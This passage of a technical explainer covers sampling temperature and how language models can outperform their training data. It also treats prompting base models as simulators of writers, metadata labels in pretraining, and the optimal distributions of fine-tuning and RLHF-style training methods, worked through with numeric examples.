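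4. A model of several specialists can beat them all if each is perfect in one area and guesses blindly elsewhere, provided that the test covers more than one area. With ten specialists and 30 possible answers, the right answer again gets 0.13 and each wrong one 0.03.

The paper defines temperature in an unusual way. It applies the softmax to the model's probabilities, whereas software applies it to the logits. At temperature 1, this turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, while the usual formula would leave them unchanged. The propositions still hold under the usual formula, because the first doesn't involve temperature and the others depend only on the limit as the temperature approaches 0, where both formulas put all the probability on the most likely option. But how low the temperature has to be can depend on the formula.

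### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters, which they call ChessFormers, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They never showed the networks a board or the rules, and they trained each one only on games between players rated below a maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500. To rate each network, they had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths they had already rated on Lichess. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

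At temperature 0.001, the networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, neither clearly outperformed the players it learned from. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move of the 1000-rated network. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice from 23% to 30%. These results fit the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

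The theory describes a vote among whole moves, but these networks write moves one character at a time. In chess notation, a knight move starts with N and a queen move with Q. If the best move is a queen move with a probability of 40%, and three knight moves have 20% each, the most likely first character is N, and a network that picks it misses the best move. The experiment shows that low temperatures helped, but its sampling only approximates the vote in the theory.

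Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because stronger players make less varied errors. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, mostly openings, the players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. Another possibility is that networks this small cannot play much above 1500 without being given the board position. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a later chess model, provides some evidence against that. Its model beat the 1500-rated ChessFormer by 163 wins to 7 with 30 draws. It beat Chess-GPT, which is about the same size as the ChessFormer and also takes games as characters, by 123 to 34 with 43 draws. These scores put Chess-GPT about 200 rating points above the ChessFormer, so size alone does not explain the ChessFormer's weaker play. Chess-GPT learned from different games, so the quality or variety of the data is a plausible cause.

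### Experts who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using facts instead of chess. They made up facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text expressing the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common.

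The same paper drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model sampled at temperature 1 is right 90% of the time, although each expert alone would be right on only half the questions. So, despite the first proposition, a model of real text might beat its writers without a low temperature. For this to happen in general, the writers who know more about a question must also write more about it. Abreu and colleagues found that accuracy rose as their simulated experts stuck more closely to what they knew, and approached 100% with enough experts.

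Zhang and colleagues caution that their result concerns the removal of errors and is no evidence that a low temperature can lead to ideas beyond the experts' reach. Abreu and colleagues did find that a model could go a little beyond its experts, using a different method. They asked questions that no single expert could answer because each required two facts known to different experts. A model with a billion parameters got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. This ability depends on how the model generalizes and has little to do with sampling settings.

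### When the favourite is wrong

The three chess players only help each other because their mistakes differ. If all three make the same mistake 60% of the time, the model gives that mistake a probability of 60% and the best move 40%. At temperature 0.5 it plays the best move only 31% of the time, and at temperature 0 it never does. Lowering the temperature also makes the model repeat common misconceptions more often and strengthens its biases. A model that picks 7 most often when asked for a random number will pick it even more often.

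Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't reliably correct them. Their simulations replaced true facts with false ones at random, so they don't show how often shared misconceptions occur in real text. A user can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the most likely answer reflects an expert consensus or a popular error.

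### Why the most probable text is poor

A story or an essay may have no single best answer for a vote to find. The most probable text is then unlike what people write, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, although it happens only about 3 times in 10 quadrillion. A typical sequence has about 70 heads. Each of these sequences is less probable than 100 heads, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all results.

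Writers similarly choose an unexpected word sometimes. A model at temperature 0 never does, so its text has fewer surprises than almost anything in its training data. Even a moderate reduction to temperature 0.5 would make the coin land heads 84% of the time, removing about half of the tails. Nguyen and colleagues note that greedy decoding often produces repetitive and generic text. They say the same of beam search, an older method that extends several partial texts at once to find a more probable whole.

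Searching harder for the most probable text can make the output worse, because every additional token lowers a text's probability. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.8 at each of 200 steps, the whole text has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. If the model gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to stopping immediately, the empty text is far more probable. In the late 2010s, researchers found that exhaustive searches for the likeliest machine translation often returned an empty one. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this problem, since an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance practically never comes up.

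### What a high temperature adds

Raising the temperature to restore variety makes unusual good words more likely, but it also makes unsuitable words more likely, and there are far more of those. For example, at some point in a story, one common word might have a probability of 90%, one rarer but good word 5%, and 5,000 unsuitable words the remaining 5% between them.

| Temperature | Common word | Rarer good word | 5,000 unsuitable words |
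|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 6.2% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 4.0% | 68% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3% | 93% |

Raising the temperature to 1.2 makes the rarer good word slightly more likely, but it also increases the share of unsuitable words fivefold. By 1.5, the good word is less likely than it was at the starting temperature.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, studied this effect with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, and recall is the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. They prove an upper limit on each that falls as the temperature rises. The limit on precision falls towards the share of all possible token sequences that make acceptable text, which is tiny. They estimate that at most about a quarter of the vocabulary could plausibly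 come next at a given point in a story. At that rate, ten tokens picked at random would all fit about once in a million attempts.

Verine and colleagues then varied the temperature in several tasks. In a simple task, where small models wrote out multiplications and the right distribution was known, recall rose with temperature at first, then fell to zero. With stories and programming problems, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. Lower temperatures raised precision in nearly every case but always reduced recall. The story results are notable because recall had so much room to rise. At temperature 1, a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on stories had a precision of 81% but a recall of only 9%.

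The evidence from programming is less direct. Verine and colleagues measured recall there as the chance of solving a problem in 100 attempts minus the chance of solving it in one. A setting that makes single attempts more reliable lowers this difference even if the model solves as many problems in 100 attempts. They conclude that a model has to learn broad coverage in training before changing the temperature can trade that coverage for quality.

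A cut-off can help if the good words are still more probable than the bad ones. In the example above, min-p at 0.05 would remove all 5,000 bad words, and temperature 2 would then give the rarer good word a 19% probability. But if training had reduced that word to the same probability as each bad word, any temperature or cut-off that made it more likely would also make thousands of bad words more likely.

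This limits what sampling settings can do for a model that has lost variety in post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) conclude in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. They rely on Verine and colleagues' findings for the effect of temperature. Their own main comparisons all used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so these comparisons don't show how much variety a higher setting would have recovered.

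## Writing a prompt that makes uncommon text likely

A prompt changes the probabilities that the network computes, so it can favor a rare good word over the rare bad words around it, which sampling settings can't do. After "The food was", the most likely next word may be "delicious". If two paragraphs in the manner of a harsh restaurant critic come first, the most likely next word may be "bland". A base model only continues text, so prompting one means writing a beginning that the desired text would probably follow.

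### How a cue changes the likely writer

A base model behaves as if it inferred what kind of writer or document it is continuing and then predicted what that writer would put next. Call the prompt x, the continuation y and the kind of writer z. Then:

P(y | x) = the sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The first factor, P(z | x), is the probability that a text beginning with x comes from a writer of kind z. The second is the probability that such a writer, having written x, continues with y. A prompt can make good text more likely by including things that good writers write and others don't, which raises P(z | x) for good writers.

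By Bayes' rule, a cue that is k times more common in expert text than in other text multiplies the odds that the writer is an expert by k. Suppose experts write 1% of the text on some subject, so the odds are 1 to 99. A technical phrase that is 50 times more common in expert text raises the odds to 50 to 99, or a 34% chance. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises them to 2,500 to 99, or 96%. Non-experts copy some cues, such as the claim to be an expert, which makes those cues weaker. A cue that is only twice as common in expert text raises the chance from 1% to about 2%.

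Suppose also that experts answer a certain question correctly 90% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time.

| Cues in the prompt | Odds of an expert | Experts' share | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | 21% |
| One, twice as common among experts | 2 to 99 | 2% | 21% |
| One, 50 times as common | 50 to 99 | 34% | 43% |
| Two, each 50 times as common | 2,500 to 99 | 96% | 87% |

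With one strong cue in the prompt, only about a third of the model's answers read like an expert's. Each sentence the model samples joins the context as further evidence about the writer, so an answer that starts with a clumsy sentence will probably stay clumsy.

The 96% depends on the cues being independent. If everyone who uses the first phrase also uses the second, adding the second leaves the share at 34%. Cues of different kinds, such as the notation, the choice of references and the sort of doubts a writer raises, are more likely to be independent than three pieces of jargon from the same textbook.

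Weak cues can add up too. Seven independent cues that are each twice as common among experts bring experts' share to 56%. A passage of 100 words, each only 5% more likely in expert text, would bring it to 57% if the words were independent. They aren't, so the gain would be smaller, but a page of good writing can still be much stronger evidence about its writer than a label is.

### Base models as simulators

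In 2022, writers on AI safety began to describe base models as simulators. On this account, a trained network is like a law of physics for text. It determines how a text continues, and in doing so produces the people in it. A detective story contains a murderer and a detective with opposite aims, and the same network predicts both without needing to have either aim. A better predictor does not always produce cleverer characters, because predicting a weak student's exam paper accurately includes predicting the mistakes.

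On this account, how well a base model answers a question depends on who the context suggests is writing, so the same model may answer badly after one prompt and well after another. It doesn't have a single level of ability, such as that of the average internet user.

Critics object that a prompt produces the text that actually follows such words, which may not be the text the user wanted. Suppose a user wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease and writes the heading of a medical paper from 2060 that reports one. Every text in the training data with such a heading is fiction, a forecast or a hoax. The heading therefore makes the model more likely to continue as a novelist would, and a better model will do so more reliably. A heading for a proof that there are infinitely many primes works much better, because correct proofs of this are common and few people write fake ones.

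Praise in a prompt has the same problem. The sentence "The following essay won a major literary prize" could introduce a prize-winning essay, but also a parody, a school exercise or an advertisement. If these follow that sentence more often than real prize-winning essays do, a base model should mostly produce them.

Another objection is that the account describes the training task but explains little about how a network performs it. The sum over writers is an identity of probability theory that holds however the writers are divided into kinds, and a network could get the left side correct without computing the terms on the right. The account also doesn't imply, as some readers have concluded, that language models can never surpass the people they imitate. A large model has learned from more writers than any person could read, and the chess networks outplayed their sources at a low temperature.

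Some evidence suggests that small networks infer the source of a text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) built 32 artificial grammars by making five choices, each between two sets of rules. They trained networks to predict text from a mixture of all the grammars, without labelling which grammar produced each text. Simple classifiers could then identify the choices from a network's internal activations better than chance, even near the start of a text. The activations therefore contain information about the source, but this doesn't show that the network uses it in the way the formula suggests.

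The simulator account fits chatbots less well than base models, because post-training gives a chatbot a lasting character that a prompt only partly replaces. The account is most useful for predicting how a base model will continue a given opening.

### Labels attached in training

Developers can make cues more reliable by adding them to the training text. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model trained on text with a control code in front, such as a word for the source. The model learns p(x | c), the probability of text x given code c, so the code affects even the first word. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports that CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, including one for reviews that a user could combine with a high or low rating.

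A code takes its meaning from the text it preceded in training. According to *BOLD* (2021), the code "Opinion" came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and "Thought" came from a forum for idle observations. A user who entered "Opinion" would therefore get text that resembles the arguments on one forum rather than a sample of human opinion.

Labels can also mark quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence based on its score, trained a 124-million-parameter model on the marked text, and sampled from it after the "good" marker. The samples' average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.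 The same classifier chose the markers and scored the samples, so people might have judged the improvement differently.

Korbak and colleagues found that the markers gave a better compromise between low toxicity and closeness to the distribution of GPT-3, a much larger model, than deleting the bad sentences did. With markers, a model can learn facts and grammar from unpleasant text and still avoid producing it.

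*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) uses the sum over writers to explain what a label does. Suppose a model learns from a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, it must infer the source from the context, and a few sentences that sound like Reddit can push it towards Reddit. When the source is an input, the model no longer needs P(z | x), and the sum reduces to the prediction for the stated source.

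Castillo and colleagues also show that a label lowers the smallest possible loss by the amount of information it gives about the coming text beyond what the context already provides. A single label with two possible values can lower this minimum by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole document. After a few paragraphs the source is usually clear from the text, so such a label should matter most at the beginning.

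### Web addresses as labels

Most training text comes from the web, so each page's address can serve as a label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training. They left the domain out for the last 10% so the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

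The addresses then worked as cues. Gao and colleagues began test questions with the address of either 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site. The figures are percentages of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
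| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 |

Each test used up to 1,000 questions, so chance could explain a drop of one point but probably not a gain of six. The average effect was smaller. When Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of ten tests and added worked examples, the model's average rose by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the standard model. An invented address can help only by resembling real ones, for instance by containing the words "fact" and "quiz".

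A Wikipedia address also reduced toxic language, even in the standard model, though the effect there was smaller. Ordinary web text evidently contains enough addresses for a model to learn something about what follows them.

The faster training has proved harder to confirm. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with various labels on the documents. They could not reproduce the advantage of Gao and colleagues' recipe, perhaps because they used different data and tests. Their own version, which put full web addresses on 90% of documents throughout training, took 60 billion tokens to reach the standard model's final score. That advantage appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Labels for educational quality, topic and format didn't speed up training.

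Labels that did nothing for training speed could still steer the output. Giving the model a suitable topic and format at test time raised its average score from 46.7% to 47.5%. Fan and colleagues also used a formula that amplifies a label's effect:

score of a token = p(token, no label) × [p(token, with label) ÷ p(token, no label)]^γ

The software rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If γ is 0, the label has no effect, and if γ is 1, the result is the model's usual prediction with the label. Suppose there are only two tokens, and one has a probability of 0.2 without the label and 0.4 with it. That token's probability rises to 0.52 at γ = 1.5, the setting Fan and colleagues mostly used, and to 0.64 at γ = 2.

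By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets measures how strongly a token indicates the label. A γ above 1 counts this evidence more than once, so it favours words that are characteristic of a topic over words that only suit it. The resulting distribution is no longer one the model learned from any group of writers, and at high γ the text can become a caricature of the label.

### What labels can cost

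A model that learns with labels may become worse at inferring the writer without them. In another experiment, Higuchi and colleagues trained some networks with labels on half the texts. These labels stated three or all five of the rule choices behind a text. The networks then had to complete texts without labels. The table shows how often the finished text was grammatical.

| Length of prompt (tokens) | No labels in training | Three labels | Five labels |
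|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Given five tokens, the networks trained with three or five labels almost always failed, and their internal activations contained little information about which grammar they were continuing. Given 25 tokens, they did as well as the other networks or better. The average loss without labels was about the same for all the networks, so the failure would not have shown up in the usual measure of training progress.

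The artificial grammars are far simpler than English, but the result fits Fan and colleagues' finding that addresses helped only with longer prompts. A prompt for a model trained with labels should either include the label or be long enough to make the source clear.

### Flawed code invites more flaws

A model's inference about the writer can also work against the user. Korbak and colleagues note that language models given low-quality code are likely to continue with more of it, even if the user wants better code. For a base model, this is correct prediction, because a file that starts with careless code usually continues that way.

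Suppose half of all programmers are careful and make a mistake in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and make one in 50%. With no code in the prompt, a model with the right probabilities assigns a 27.5% chance to a mistake in any given function. If the prompt contains one faulty function, the probability that its author is careless rises to 91%, and the model makes a mistake in the next function 46% of the time. If the prompt contains one sound function instead, the model makes a mistake in the next one 21% of the time.

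A faulty function is stronger evidence of how careful the programmer is than a sound one, because careful programmers rarely write faulty code, while even careless ones write sound code half the time. A single bad line can therefore undo the effect of several good ones. Cleaning up a draft before asking a model to continue it often works better than adding a comment that asks for good work, since anyone can write such a comment.

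### Telling a chat model that it is an expert

Many prompting guides recommend beginning with a sentence such as "You are an expert physicist". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested this on chat models, using personas of different lengths. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, every expert persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least. Accuracy fell in all four subject groups.

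MT-Bench scores answers to open-ended questions out of ten, in eight categories. A long persona raised scores in five categories and lowered them in three.

| Category | Change in score with a long expert persona |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Writing, role-play and reasoning also improved. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so the smaller changes mean little. The paper's explanation is that personas harm tasks that rely on knowledge and skills from pre-training, and help where how the model answers matters more. The science questions don't fit this explanation neatly, since they also require knowledge. The effects varied with the model and the persona's position in the prompt.

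The formula suggests why such a persona might not help. Post-training has already taught a chat model to answer exam questions as well as it can, so the persona may do little to make a knowledgeable writer more likely. The sentence is also a poor cue because physicists rarely open an explanation by announcing their expertise. It may mainly make the model sound like an expert, which suits some readers and tasks but doesn't add knowledge.

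### Simulating students who make mistakes

Asking a capable model to perform badly in a specified way tests whether a prompt can select an uncommon writer. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) described students who had mastered some areas of school mathematics but not others, and asked Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o to answer as those students would. They wanted to help trainee teachers practise.

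The main tests used 100 multiple-choice questions for each of grades 4 and 5. Grade 4 covered four skills, each either present or missing, which makes 16 possible students, and grade 5 covered three, which makes 8. Apartsin and colleagues compared prompts that told the model to answer questions correctly in some areas and wrongly in others, prompts that gave examples of such answers, and prompts that did both.

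They measured the error as the root mean square difference between the target for each skill (1 if the student has it, 0 if not) and the share of questions answered correctly. With both instructions and examples, the error was 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5. With only one of the two, it was between 0.46 and 0.59, about the same as the 0.5 that a model would score if it ignored the description and got half the questions right in every area.

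The reported error of 0.08 seems inconsistent with some of the detailed results. For one grade 4 student, Claude answered 85% and 79% of questions correctly in the two areas the student had mastered, which implies an error of at least 0.13 for that student. The large gap between the prompts is more informative than the exact values.

The models also differed in how well they imitated a student who lacked certain skills. Claude's accuracy in the missing skills fell to 7.6% of its normal level in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5, while its accuracy in the others stayed close to normal. GPT-4o still answered 38% of grade 4 fraction questions correctly when the student was supposed to lack that skill. DeepSeek was good at the mathematics but tended not to make mistakes when it was supposed to.

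Claude's low scores are a success by this measure, but they don't resemble a real student's. Each question had four options, so a child who knew nothing about fractions would guess right about 25% of the time. A model can only score well below that by recognizing the correct answer and avoiding it. Claude was following an instruction to be wrong, not predicting what a child with a particular misunderstanding would write. Apartsin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model specific misconceptions and looked only at the chosen answers, not at explanations or conversation.

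### Choosing cues

A good cue is much more common in the wanted text than in other text, even if most of the wanted text lacks it. A phrase that appears in 90% of expert articles and 45% of other articles only doubles the odds that the author is an expert. One that appears in 5% of expert articles and 0.1% of others multiplies those odds by 50. Prompt writers will therefore find better cues by asking what a poor imitation would lack than by asking what good examples have in common.

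With a base model, examples usually work better than instructions. On the web, a request for a brilliant short story may be followed by other requests, a discussion of contest rules or an amateur's attempt. Three brilliant stories laid out as in an anthology are likely to be followed by a fourth. The model will also copy whatever else the examples share, including their length, subject and faults, so the examples should differ in every respect the user wants to leave open.

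Instructions are far more effective with chat models, because post-training teaches these models to follow requests. Instructions suit requirements that a user can state exactly, such as the audience, the format or the facts to include. Asking for several different answers at once can also change how varied they are. Examples are better for qualities that are easier to recognize than to describe, such as a tone of voice. The simulated students show that a chat model may need both instructions and examples when the request goes against its usual behaviour.

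No cue can select a writer who isn't in the training data. Suppose someone trained a chess network like Zhang and colleagues' on games between players rated up to 1500, but put the players' ratings at the top of each game. A heading of 1000 or 1400 would select a kind of player the network had seen, but the training loss wouldn't constrain its predictions after a heading of 2500, because no games in the data had players that strong.

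The network might extend the trend from weaker to stronger players and play somewhat better than a 1500-rated player. It might treat 2500 like the nearest rating in its training data, or produce moves of no recognizable standard. Each of these would be extrapolation, and the result depends on how the network generalizes. In chess, a few hundred games against an opponent of known strength would show whether the heading had worked. When a prompt asks for a proof or a medical treatment better than any yet written, the answer needs a similar outside check, because the training data already contains many convincing imitations of one.

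## Choosing a training method by the distribution it aims at

A prompt changes a model's probabilities for one request, while post-training changes them for everyone who uses the model afterwards. One way to predict a training method's effect is to ask which distribution would score best on its objective. Real training stops before reaching that distribution, but if the distribution has little variety, more data and computing power won't add any.

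*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the main training methods by the distribution each one aims at. The table follows the same approach.

| Method | Distribution at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The example answers, in the proportions in which they occur |
| Distillation (learning from another model) | The other model's distribution |
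| RLHF with a KL penalty, or DPO | The reference model's distribution, with high-reward answers multiplied up |
| RLVR with a KL penalty | The same, with one multiplier for all correct answers |
| RLVR without a KL penalty | Any distribution that contains only correct answers |

### Supervised fine-tuning copies its examples

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, so the best-scoring model reproduces the mix of answers in its examples. If 70% of the example answers to a kind of request are formal and 30% are playful, that model answers such requests formally 70% of the time. A developer who wants varied answers has to include that variety in the examples.

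Strictly, training matches the model to the example answers for each prompt. Most datasets contain one answer per prompt, and the loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. The model's answers stay varied because it learns from many similar prompts at once and training ends before it has memorized every example. Many passes over a small dataset make the model more likely to recite it.

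Minimising the loss also does nothing to preserve behaviour that the examples lack. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat a model as a mixture of an old behaviour with weight w and a new one with weight 1 − w. If the two don't overlap and all the training examples show the new one, the old behaviour adds −ln(1 − w) to the loss, which is 0.69 nats at a weight of 50% and 0.01 nats at 1%. The loss is therefore lowest when w is zero. If old examples make up some share of the data, such as 20%, the optimal w equals that share. The mixture leaves out prompts, and a real network may keep an old behaviour for requests that don't resemble the new examples.

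Distillation trains a model to match another model, the teacher, instead of human examples. The learner can imitate answers the teacher wrote, or it can write answers itself and move the probabilities it gives them towards the teacher's. Huang and colleagues show that both versions have the same optimum, and that the second gives less noisy updates when the two models are already close. When the models are far apart, its updates can be much noisier.

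### A reward multiplies the old probabilities

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence of the model from the reference model

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and both averages run over the model's own answers. Write π(y) for the probability the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The best distribution is then

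π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the proof, which takes three steps:

1. The objective is the average, over the model's answers, of r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)].
2. Taking logarithms in the formula for π\* gives r(y) = β ln [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. With this in place of r(y), the π_ref terms cancel, and the objective becomes β ln Z minus β times the average of ln [π(y)/π\*(y)].
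3. That last average is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Suppose a reference model gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good ones 9% and excellent ones 1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The target distribution multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.9, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing these by their sum, 1.22, gives 74%, 20% and 6%. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and excellent answers rise to 84%.

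| β | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 2.00 | 4.60 |

At β = 0.25, a kind of answer that the model used to give once in a hundred attempts has become its default. The reward can change the ranking in a way that no temperature setting could, because it adds information about quality that the probabilities lack. The reward also applies to whole answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model one token at a time towards a particular text.

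The formula amplifies errors in the reward just as strongly. Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 is odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores at 4. These answers make up 0.4% of the optimum at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.25. Lambert argues that RLHF needs a constraint because its reward is, at best, a proxy for what developers want. A low β is therefore safe only if the reward model correctly scores very unusual answers, which raters have seen least.

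DPO aims at the same distribution without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a chance of winning a comparison:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters prefer A 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1. Step 2 of the proof expresses each reward through the model's own probabilities, and the unknown Z drops out of the difference between two rewards. DPO can therefore adjust the model until its probabilities imply the raters' choices. But if raters choose A every time, no finite difference in reward fits the data, so the optimum gives B zero probability, whatever β is. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so DPO depends on early stopping and on what the network learns from other pairs to avoid this extreme.

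### Equally good answers keep their old odds

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so an answer that was 100 times as likely as another before training is still 100 times as likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for every β, so weakening the penalty does not improve the rarer answer's odds against the more common one.

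RLVR is the clearest case, because every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. Suppose a model solves a problem with a standard method 20% of the time, solves it with an elegant method 0.2% of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is correct in over 99.9% of attempts. It uses the standard method in about 99% of its answers and the elegant one in about 1%. The elegant method is now five times as common, but a sample of ten answers will probably still not include it.

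Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common. The higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so with β this small, the optimal distribution puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

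Between these extremes, β decides whether a common answer with a lower reward beats a rare one with a higher reward. The two are equally likely when

β = difference in reward ÷ difference in ln π_ref

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one, about a seventh as likely, had a reward of 1. By the formula, the two should become equally likely at β = 0.132. As predicted, the simulated model favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. In the table above, excellent answers overtake ordinary ones at a β of about 0.44.

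GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that correctly solving the training problem reduces variety. Their argument is convincing for small differences in reward, but for ties it depends on their definition of diversity, which requires all high-reward answers to have a high probability. A model with odds of 100 to 1 between two equally rewarded answers already fails that test before training. The result explains why reinforcement learning doesn't even out the odds between equally good answers, but not why those odds would become more uneven.

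The entropy of a model's answers can fall just because more of them are correct, so a fall doesn't prove that the model has got worse. Huang and colleagues split this entropy into a part for correct answers, a part for wrong ones, and a small remainder. Wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones in their experiments. If wrong answers have an entropy of 40 nats and correct ones 10, the total for a model that goes from 20% to 80% correct drops from 34.5 nats to 16.5, even if its correct answers are as varied as before.

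### Why "forward KL covers, reverse KL seeks modes" misleads

Textbooks often say that the direction of the KL divergence determines how much variety a model keeps. The forward direction, which pre-training uses, heavily penalizes missing any part of the target, while the reverse direction penalizes this less. Reinforcement learning normally uses the reverse KL as its penalty, and some researchers have replaced it with the forward KL in the hope of more variety.

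The textbook rule comes from models that are too simple to match their target. If the target has two separate peaks and the model can only represent one bell curve, forward KL gives a wide curve over both peaks, while reverse KL gives a narrow curve over one. GX-Chen and colleagues show in small simulations that a model flexible enough to represent both peaks matches the target with either KL. Language models are much closer to this flexible case.

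The rule also assumes that the divergence is measured from the distribution the developer wants. In reinforcement learning the penalty measures the distance from the reference model, which isn't the goal. Switching to forward KL changes the goal itself, to a different formula:

π\*(y) = β × π_ref(y) ÷ (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old odds relative to each other. In the example with ordinary, good and excellent answers, this formula gives 45%, 9% and 47% at β = 1, compared with 74%, 20% and 6% under the reverse penalty, so the supposedly covering penalty puts nearly eight times as much probability on the excellent answers. At β = 0.25 it gives 11%, 2% and 87%, which also leaves more probability on the ordinary answers than the reverse penalty does. Neither penalty produces more diverse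 answers in general, so a developer has to work out the optimum for the actual rewards and β.

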